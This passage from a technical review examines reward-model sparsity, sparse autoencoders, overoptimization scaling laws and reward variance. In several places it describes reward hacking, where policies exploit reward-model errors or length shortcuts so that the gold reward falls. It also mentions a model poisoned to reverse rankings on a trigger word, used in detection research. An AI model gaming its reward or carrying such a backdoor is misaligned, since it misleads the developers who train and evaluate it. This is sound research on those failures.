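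Language-model features may not meet the condition. A simpler, stricter version of it requires correlations between features to be below 1/(32k), or about 0.0008 for k = 40 features. In 10,000 pairs, even unrelated features have correlations of about 0.01 by chance.

### Does the penalty help on real preferences?

Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on rm-static, which has 76,300 human-labelled pairs, and on SHP, the Reddit set. They first froze Llama-3.2-1B, whose hidden state has 2,048 entries, and trained only the scoring layer. The penalty raised accuracy by at least three points. On rm-static it kept about 92 non-zero weights with 800 training pairs and about 154 with 3,200. The numbers for SHP were similar.

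The count rose by two thirds as the data grew, whereas it should have levelled off if preferences depended on a fixed set of about 90 entries. Part of the rise is automatic, though, because β shrinks with n. The three-point gain isn't specific evidence for sparsity either. With more weights than pairs, an unpenalised scoring layer can fit any labels, so other kinds of regularisation might have helped just as much.

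They then trained all the weights and penalised only those in the scoring layer:

| Base model | rm-static: without penalty, with penalty | SHP: without penalty, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 60.5, 61.8 | 60.8, 62.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.8, 67.7 | 64.4, 65.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.4, 69.4 | 66.5, 67.3 |

The penalty adds 0.8 to 1.3 points. For the 1B model, this is a little over half of what moving to the 3B model adds. Each penalised figure is the best result from 13 penalty strengths, so it is slightly inflated. The theory no longer applies, because the features change during training. The network could double its hidden states and halve the scoring weights, which would halve the penalty and leave every reward the same.

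All these tests use same-source test data. A different argument is needed for new preference data.

### Sparse rules on shifted data

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a guarantee for test data that differ from the training data. Suppose the true rule for labelling examples depends on at most k of d features. Take enough training examples, about

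(V + k log d) / ε

where V measures how flexible rules on k features can be (their VC dimension) and ε is the error the developer will accept. Then, with high probability, every rule on at most k features that fits all the training labels has an error of at most ε on the test data. The condition is that the features used by either the true rule or the learned one have the same joint distribution in training and test. All the other features can change in any way.

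The condition has to include the features that the learned rule uses. Suppose the true rule is that the correct response wins, and every training response is in English. Another rule could be that the correct response wins in English and the wrong one wins in every other language. This rule fits the training pairs perfectly but gets every French pair wrong. The theorem gives no guarantee for it on French pairs because the rule uses language as a feature. A learner biased towards rules with fewer features would choose the true rule.

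Sparsity reduces the number of features on which training and test data have to overlap, though it doesn't create that overlap. Suppose each feature has an independent 1% chance of shifting between the two datasets. If the true and learned rules use ten features between them, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten has shifted. With 80 features the chance is 45%, and with 4,096 it is practically zero.

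Overlap can also be partial. If a kind of response makes up 10% of the test data but only 1% of the training data, the theorem requires roughly ten times as many examples. If that kind never occurs in the training data, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to noisy labels, but the extension is too weak for most preference data. With perfect overlap, it limits the test error to about the lowest training error of any sparse rule plus the lowest combined training and test error of any such rule. If annotators are so inconsistent that the best rule misjudges a quarter of pairs in both datasets, the limit is 25% + 50% = 75%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

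They illustrate the idea with US census data. They trained an l1-penalised model to predict whether people in California earn more than $50,000, then tested it on people in Texas. Weakening the penalty let more of the 711 features in:

| Features used | Accuracy, California | Accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

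Going from 102 features to 702 made no difference to performance on held-out Californians, but performance in Texas fell by 9.5 points. A developer who looked only at same-source test data would have missed this drop. Most of it came from the last hundred features, and tripling the number from 102 to 311 had almost no effect. Aaronson and colleagues treat the experiment as an association because they can't check the theorem's condition on real data. The experiment also didn't involve preferences between texts.

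### Which features count as features

The theorem takes the list of features as given. Aaronson and colleagues connect this to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards, so every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "Emeralds are green" looks simpler than "emeralds are grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

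Reward models have the same problem with hidden states. A reward that depends only on the first of two features might have weights (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0.71, 0.71). Every response keeps its score, but the reward now depends on two features. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation would turn one non-zero weight into 4,096. Effective dimension avoids this particular problem because a rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

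Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. It counts the directions in feature space that a rule uses. The linear reward ⟨u, h⟩ depends on exactly one direction, u, so by this count all linear rewards are equally sparse. The number of examples needed also grows in proportion to d again, instead of k log d. To benefit from sparsity, a developer needs a particular set of axes, only a few of which affect the reward.

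### How sparse autoencoders look for better axes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites hidden states in terms of a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Its encoder turns a hidden state z into feature strengths f. Its decoder adds up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength, to get a reconstruction ẑ. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

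The first term keeps the information in z and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K strongest features. Training uses no preference labels.

A hidden state z with two entries could hold three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder computes each feature's strength by taking the inner product of z with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. For z = (2, 0), the strengths are 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact.

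The encoder can give wrong values when features occur together. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, z is (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder outputs only 0.5 for each. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that both sparse autoencoders and linear probes fail on new combinations of known concepts. Sparse coding, which searches for the sparsest explanation of each hidden state separately, recovers the underlying features. In the example, it would correctly return 1, 1 and 0. Failure on new combinations is relevant to reward models because new preference data may well combine familiar features in unfamiliar ways.

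Autoencoder features also have a mixed record on shifted data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares classifiers built on these features with ordinary logistic regression on eight shifted datasets, some of which change the language or replace historical figures with cartoon characters. The ordinary classifiers generally did better.

### SparseRM

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a published autoencoder to build a very small reward model. They run about 1,000 preference pairs through Gemma-2-9B and record how often each autoencoder feature is active in preferred and in rejected responses. They keep the 128 features most associated with preferred responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. They then feed the inner products of the hidden state with these features' 256 directions into a small scoring network, the only part they train.

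That network has 0.13 million trained parameters, while the four reward models they compare it with have 39 to 108 million. SparseRM was the most accurate on questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. Changing the input to the scoring network gave these accuracies:

| Input | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
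| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions score only 1.4 to 2.9 points below the selected ones, so most of SparseRM's accuracy comes from the base model's hidden states and a modest part from the autoencoder. The sparse feature strengths average 90.7%, about the same as random directions at 90.6%.

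The whole hidden state does at least as well as the selected directions on pairs from the same source as the training data, but Liu and colleagues argue that sparsity helps on new data. They had a policy write pairs of responses, dropped the pairs in which the intended winner got the lower reward, and trained the policy on the rest. The policy scored 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2% on the three datasets with SparseRM as the filter, and 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9% with the whole-state version. SparseRM led on all three, but the two safety tests have about 1,000 pairs each, so their scores have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points. Repeating this test with random directions would show whether the autoencoder helps or whether any 256 numbers would work as well.

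### SARM

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the autoencoder inside a reward model called SARM. They take the first half of the layers of an 8B Llama model and attach an encoder with 65,536 features. For each response, the encoder keeps only the 192 strongest features, and the reward is a weighted sum of their strengths. They freeze the encoder and train the Llama layers and the weights in the sum on Skywork's 80,000 pairs.

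SARM, a 4.3B model, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2. Skywork's own 8B model, trained on the same pairs, scored 71.8%, and a 70B Tulu model scored 72.2%. Most of SARM's lead over the Skywork model comes from questions with several right answers (79.6% against 71.7%), and it scored lower than that model on factual accuracy and safety. The 8B Llama model in Skywork-Reward-V2, which had better training data, scored far higher than all three.

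The comparison at equal size is more informative:

| Encoder in the 4.3B model | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 68.4 |
| Autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 |
| Autoencoder trained on the last token of each sentence | 73.6 |

A good set of features improves results by 5.2 points over a random set with the same parameter count. A comparison with an ordinary scoring layer on the same half-depth model would also be useful, because it would show whether the random encoder made results worse.

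SparseRM and SARM are both called sparse reward models, but SARM trains about 3.5 billion parameters, roughly 27,000 times as many as SparseRM. Yao and colleagues measure sparsity by k, the number of non-zero weights in the reward, and neither model is sparse in that sense. SARM limits how many features are active for one response, but across many responses its reward can depend on all 65,536. SparseRM uses 256 directions for every response, which makes its reward low-dimensional, but its inputs are rarely zero.

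SARM offers a way to inspect the reward. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from the texts that activate it. For example, a feature active on harmful advice had a negative weight, and one active on ethical considerations had a positive weight. When they increased the weight of a safety feature, safe answers to safety questions got higher rewards, while the rewards for other responses hardly changed.

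### Detecting unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses autoencoder features to find and repair errors in existing reward models. A preference is unstable if the model ranks a pair of responses correctly but reverses the ranking after a change that keeps the meaning. The researchers produced such reversals by having GPT-4o rephrase the words that most influenced the score, or by adding a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They also used a model poisoned to reverse its rankings when a trigger word appears in the prompt.

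They then trained a classifier to tell reversed pairs from ordinary ones. For reworded pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, a classifier that used raw hidden states was right 51 to 56% of the time, close to guessing. With autoencoder features, it was right 92 to 95% of the time across four reward models.

Sparsity may be only part of the explanation. Both classifiers received averages over all the tokens in a response. Raw hidden states have positive and negative entries that can cancel in an average, but feature strengths are never negative, so a feature that is strongly active on one token still raises the average.

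To repair the rankings, the researchers tried suppressing the features that rewording or added phrases activate most. They also tried adding a learned correction, a weighted sum of all the autoencoder features, to the reward. These are the results for the 8B Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2 on the harmlessness data:

| Repair | Reversed pairs put right | Ordinary pairs still right | RewardBench 2 (87.0 before) |
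|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, reworded pairs | 29.5% | 85.8% | 81.4 |
| Correction, reworded pairs | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.1 |
| Suppression, added phrases | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3 |
| Correction, added phrases | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4 |

The test includes only those ordinary pairs that the model originally ranked correctly, so any change to their ranking lowers accuracy. In a mixture of ordinary and reversed pairs, the correction for rewording raises accuracy only if more than about 23% of the pairs are reversed. For added phrases, the threshold is about 5%.

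The correction, which can use every feature, also preserved accuracy on RewardBench 2 much better than changing a selected set of features did. This supports the claim that autoencoders provide useful axes, but not the further claim that a reward should depend on only a few of them.

### A few base rewards

A reward can also be simple because it combines a few functions, each of which may be complicated. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each user's reward as

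r = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Jφ_J

A single network learns the base functions φ from many users' choices, and each new user needs only J weights λ. With 40 answers from each new user in the PRISM dataset, predictions improved as J rose to six but improved little after that. Each extra function describes users more finely but adds a weight to estimate from the same answers. With 40 answers, d/n is 0.15 for six weights and 0.30 for twelve.

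Different base functions can produce the same rewards. For example, replacing φ₁ and φ₂ with their sum and difference, and adjusting the λs to match, leaves every score unchanged. This change can alter which functions a user "depends on", but not J, the number of base functions. J is therefore a more robust measure than the number of non-zero weights.

Six base functions mean that users differ in about six ways, not that any one person's reward is easy to compute. PRISM doesn't have many users rating the same responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add labels from language models playing the users. The six functions may therefore partly describe those models.

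A trial with 28 volunteers is better evidence about new annotators. It combined base functions learned from simulated users with 15 answers from each volunteer. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57 to 77%). Size still mattered for learning the base functions, but the gap between larger and smaller networks narrowed as training data grew.

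### The sparsest reward can be a bad one

A reward that depends only on response length has k = 1, the smallest possible value for a reward that ranks responses at all. With 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs, k log(d/k)/n is 0.0008, so a developer could estimate such a reward almost perfectly. But the theory assumes that the true reward is sparse in the same features, and the formula can't be used to check this.

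Suppose the longer response wins in 65% of training pairs but only 40% of new pairs, because the new annotators like concise answers. A reward that favours length is then right 65% of the time on same-source test data and 40% of the time on the new data. Response lengths could have the same distribution in both datasets, so the overlap condition would hold even though preferences about length had changed. If length is the only feature available, the noisy-label result of Aaronson and colleagues limits the error to 35% + 95% = 130%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

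An l1 penalty can make a reward model more likely to learn a shortcut. For example, one reward might put a weight of 1 on response length, while another spreads its weight evenly over 40 features of correctness, at about 0.16 each. The two weight vectors have the same l2 norm, but the l1 penalty is 1 for the first and about 6.3 for the second. If both rewards fit the training pairs about equally well, the penalty favours the one based on length. Reward models already tend to learn length shortcuts even without the penalty.

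Ranking rewards by feature count alone would put the length reward first. Testing it on pairs of equally long responses would reveal its weakness, because it would give both responses the same score and so have an accuracy of 50%.

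## Model size when a policy is optimised against the reward model

A benchmark tests every reward model on the same preference pairs, but when a policy is optimised against a reward model, the test data depend on that reward model's errors. This is because the policy moves towards responses the reward model scores highly, including ones it overrates. For example, if a reward model favours length, the policy will write longer and longer answers, so a developer may discover the bias even without testing the reward model on equally long responses.

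Benchmark accuracy is therefore an uncertain guide to the value of a larger reward model. The larger model may make far fewer errors on the extreme responses that optimisation produces, in which case its benchmark score understates its advantage. Or it may be more accurate on ordinary pairs but no better than a smaller model on the extreme responses.

### Selection and divergence

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest form of optimisation because it doesn't change the policy's weights. Suppose the score of a response is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest-scoring response favours positive errors, so the best of 16 has an average score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. If a larger reward model had errors half as large, the selected response would average 1.58 in quality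 and 0.39 in error.

In this example, choosing from more responses always improves quality, but by less than the scores increase. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently among extreme responses. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the score may keep rising at lengths where extra words no longer help.

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. It is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. A policy that stops writing half of its responses and writes the other half twice as often has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. For best-of-N sampling, the usual formula is

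KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.8 for 16 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

### The formulas from 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Human labels for so many optimised responses would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

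The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward R followed these formulas:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

A higher α makes the initial gains faster, and a higher β makes them turn into losses sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results for up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

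For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as proxies grew. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses to reach. If a larger proxy halves β, the peak doubles to 2.5 but moves to a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion responses, so a developer would run out of computing time long before overoptimising.

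In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy, so size affected the gold reward only through β. The difference in gold reward between two proxies is (β₁ − β₂) d ln d, which is zero at a divergence of 1 and four times as large at a divergence of 16 as at 4. By this formula, a larger reward model would help little in a short training run but a great deal in a long one.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the average loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 (random guessing gives 0.693). Above about 2,000 comparisons, larger proxies generally improved faster as data was added.

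Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of model size and training data produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true in general, a developer could ignore parameter count and look only at performance on test data from the same source as the training data.

The gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, and the largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. Larger proxies may therefore have done better partly because they were more similar to the gold model. The experiment also does not account for any disagreement between the gold model and people.

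The reinforcement learning formula also fit methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, applied it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### Preference data as the limit

Gao and colleagues found no comparably clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain is roughly

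gain ≈ σ √(2 × min(ln(pM), K))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Parameter count does not appear.

The proof treats the gold reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The first half of the proof concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore at best pick the highest of about 2pM draws, and the expected maximum of n draws is at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean.

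The second half limits the gain according to the policy's divergence from the starting policy, which chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. For a divergence of K, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Setting t to √(2K)/σ gives the lowest limit, σ√(2K). The smaller of the limits from the two halves applies.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks the responses. The policy then picks the best relevant response. The gain depends on ln(p√(2M)) instead of ln(pM), so for large M the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2.

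When data are the limit, the gain is proportional to the square root of ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises ln(pM) from 6.4 to 12.6, and the gain grows by about 40%. If only 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt, ln(pM) rises from 1.8 to 8.0 and the gain roughly doubles.

Model size could still matter even though it isn't in the formula. The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third, however similar. A larger base model might be better at generalising from one response to another, but the theory excludes such generalisation, except for what p captures about overlap between prompts.

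In experiments with real reward models, a 70B gold model labelled responses from a 4B Qwen3 policy, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy and each amount of data, Aouad and colleagues found the number of responses N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. A straight line against √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak for the 0.6B proxy, 98.9% for the 1.7B and 97.2% for the 4B. For the 0.6B proxy, a line against ln M explained 99.0%, but a line against √M explained only 80.3%. When noise changed a third of the labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies were still about 95 to 96%.

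These percentages describe the shape of each curve, not its height. Each proxy size has a fitted line with its own starting level and slope, and the paper proposes no formula for how the attained gain depends on size. A 4B proxy could gain twice as much as a 0.6B one and fit equally well. The results therefore suggest that all three sizes have the same diminishing returns to data, but they don't measure the benefit of a larger proxy.

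The larger datasets also had more varied prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A developer who spread 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might do much better than the curve suggests.

The range of N is also puzzling. Choosing from 8,192 responses gives a divergence of 8.0. If p were 1, the upper limit would stop rising at about 3,000 comparisons, yet the gains continued up to 300,000. This could be explained either by a p of 1% or less or by the gap between the upper limit and what the constructed policy attains.

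### Generative judges in the training loop

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) measures the effect of size directly, using generative reward models, or judges, for creative writing. The researchers trained a 32B Qwen3 model as the gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label other pairs of stories, and trained judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters on those labels.

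Answer-only judges learned from the gold labels to output A or B directly. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct verdict. Each judge was then used to train a policy by online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the update made the winning story more probable. The gold judge compared stories from saved versions of all the policies to give each version an Elo rating. A 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

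Doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with about 136 more Elo points for the policy, averaged over the five best versions from each run. A policy with that lead would win 69% of comparisons. For reasoning judges, the increase was 116 points. Doubling the size of the policy itself was associated with 176 more points under answer-only judges and 119 more under reasoning judges. These estimates come from a regression with six coefficients fitted to only 16 runs, so they describe this experiment better than they would predict another.

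The individual runs are less regular. These are the ratings of a 4B policy:

| Judge size | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |

The 8B reasoning judge trained a slightly better policy than the 14B one, and its lead was similar when Raychev and colleagues compared only the best version of each (1,507 against 1,451). The 4B answer-only judge produced a policy rated 1,467, so the gain from 4B to 14B was about 90 points per doubling, well below the fitted 136. Even so, larger answer-only judges continued to train better policies after judge size exceeded policy size.

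### A more accurate judge, a worse policy

On held-out pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels more often than the answer-only judge at every size. In training, the order usually reversed:

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead in Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 159 (133 to 214) |
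| 4B | 4B | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 243 (189 to 343) |

Training against the less accurate judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals account for chance variation in the comparisons between stories, but not for variation from retraining the models.

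In one clear case of overoptimisation, a 4B policy's rating from the reasoning judge it was trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had dropped an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

The same mismatch appeared within a single judge, so the type of judge can't be the whole explanation. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy. This suggests that validation results aren't enough to determine how well a reward model withstands optimisation, at least for generative judges.

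How much a wrong verdict changes the policy's update depends on the pair, so two judges with equal error rates can push a policy in different directions. The relevant pairs also consist of the policy's own stories rather than the human-written ones in the validation set. Raychev and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the reversal but did not measure it.

The evidence for the reversal has serious limits. Every model belongs to the Qwen3 family, and the only task is creative writing. The two kinds of judge also differ in training method, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model, which may have given the answer-only judges an advantage. A different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 (52.5%), which is indistinguishable from a tie.

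A high gold rating also doesn't guarantee good writing. When a 4B answer-only judge trained a 4B policy, 94% of the stories from the policy's best version began with the same line.

### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

A size sweep with scalar reward models is more favourable to both size and accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Nvidia, 2025) trained reward models from Qwen2.5 chat models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs, then used each one to train a 7B policy. The 72B reward model produced the best policy on Arena-Hard after correction for style. The smaller ones noticeably lowered the policy's Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding results.

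The 72B model scored only about three points higher than the 7B one on RewardBench (95.2 against 92.0), so the benchmark was a poor guide to such a difference. Smaller reward models also needed extra measures, such as a divergence penalty, to keep policy training stable, while the 72B model did not. Policy training could collapse on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, and larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better.

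The Nvidia team used RewardBench to choose between reward models and found that those with low scores usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always lead to the best policy. Malik and colleagues similarly describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, and as a better guide for best-of-N sampling.

The choice of test partly determines how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained an 8B policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' cultural awareness. Accuracy on a new benchmark designed to test cultural awareness explained over 60%.

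A closer match between benchmark and task doesn't always help much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' rankings on three benchmarks of personal preferences with their results in reinforcement learning. The rank correlations were 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two. After rounding, all three match multiples of 1/35, as they would if six models were ranked, and with six models even 0.37 is far from statistically significant.

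The correlations remained weak with more reward models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They measured accuracy on the prompts used for training, which made the test highly relevant. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

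Their explanation is that accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors are harmless or even useful. Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy is much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one, reinforcement learning at first makes the mediocre response even more probable, and the policy can stay stuck on it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 is less accurate, but the policy trained on it moves directly to the best response.

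Shang and colleagues therefore tried a modified accuracy measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the rejected response still scores below the policy's average, since training generally won't make such a response more probable. This measure usually predicted the policy's gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

Reward models of equal size can also perform similarly at choosing the best of several responses (best-of-N sampling) but differ in reinforcement learning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three such models built on the same 3B Llama model. Two of them led to rapid reward hacking during policy training, in which the policy exploited the reward model's errors and its gold reward fell.

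### Reward variance

Differences between reward models may also come from how widely they spread the scores of the responses a policy actually writes, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls reward variance. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three typical responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 with one reward model, and −1, 0 and 1 with another. Both models rank the responses identically, but the first gives the policy very little signal to learn from.

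Putting all reward models on the same overall scale doesn't remove the problem, because a reward model can give widely varying scores to responses the policy almost never writes and similar scores to the ones it does write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the scores on the policy's own responses, raised to the power −1/3. If this variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

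They tested the idea with reward models that all started from the same 2.8B model, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself. They also built an artificial reward model with perfect rankings and compressed scores:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
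| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, a proxy worked better than the gold reward itself, but with longer training, policies trained on a proxy levelled off sooner and could get worse.

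After one pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses had a correlation of −0.51, but Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial model accounts for part of this negative correlation. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from six reward models.

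Low accuracy was also harmful. In a second experiment with four public reward models, an inaccurate 2B Gemma model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not in the gold reward. The most effective of the four also differed between policies, so no single ranking by size could have been right for every policy.

*ReDit* (2025) provides some support of a different kind. It adds random noise to rewards that can take only a few values, such as right or wrong, and reports faster learning and better policies. The noise increases the variance of the rewards without adding information about quality.

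Variance matters much less for best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. If larger reward models do better in best-of-N sampling, it must therefore be because they rank responses better, while in reinforcement learning it could also be because their scores are more spread out. Nobody seems to have varied the size of reward models while holding reward variance fixed, so it is unclear how much of the 72B model's success in the Nvidia experiment came from better rankings and how much from a wider spread of scores.
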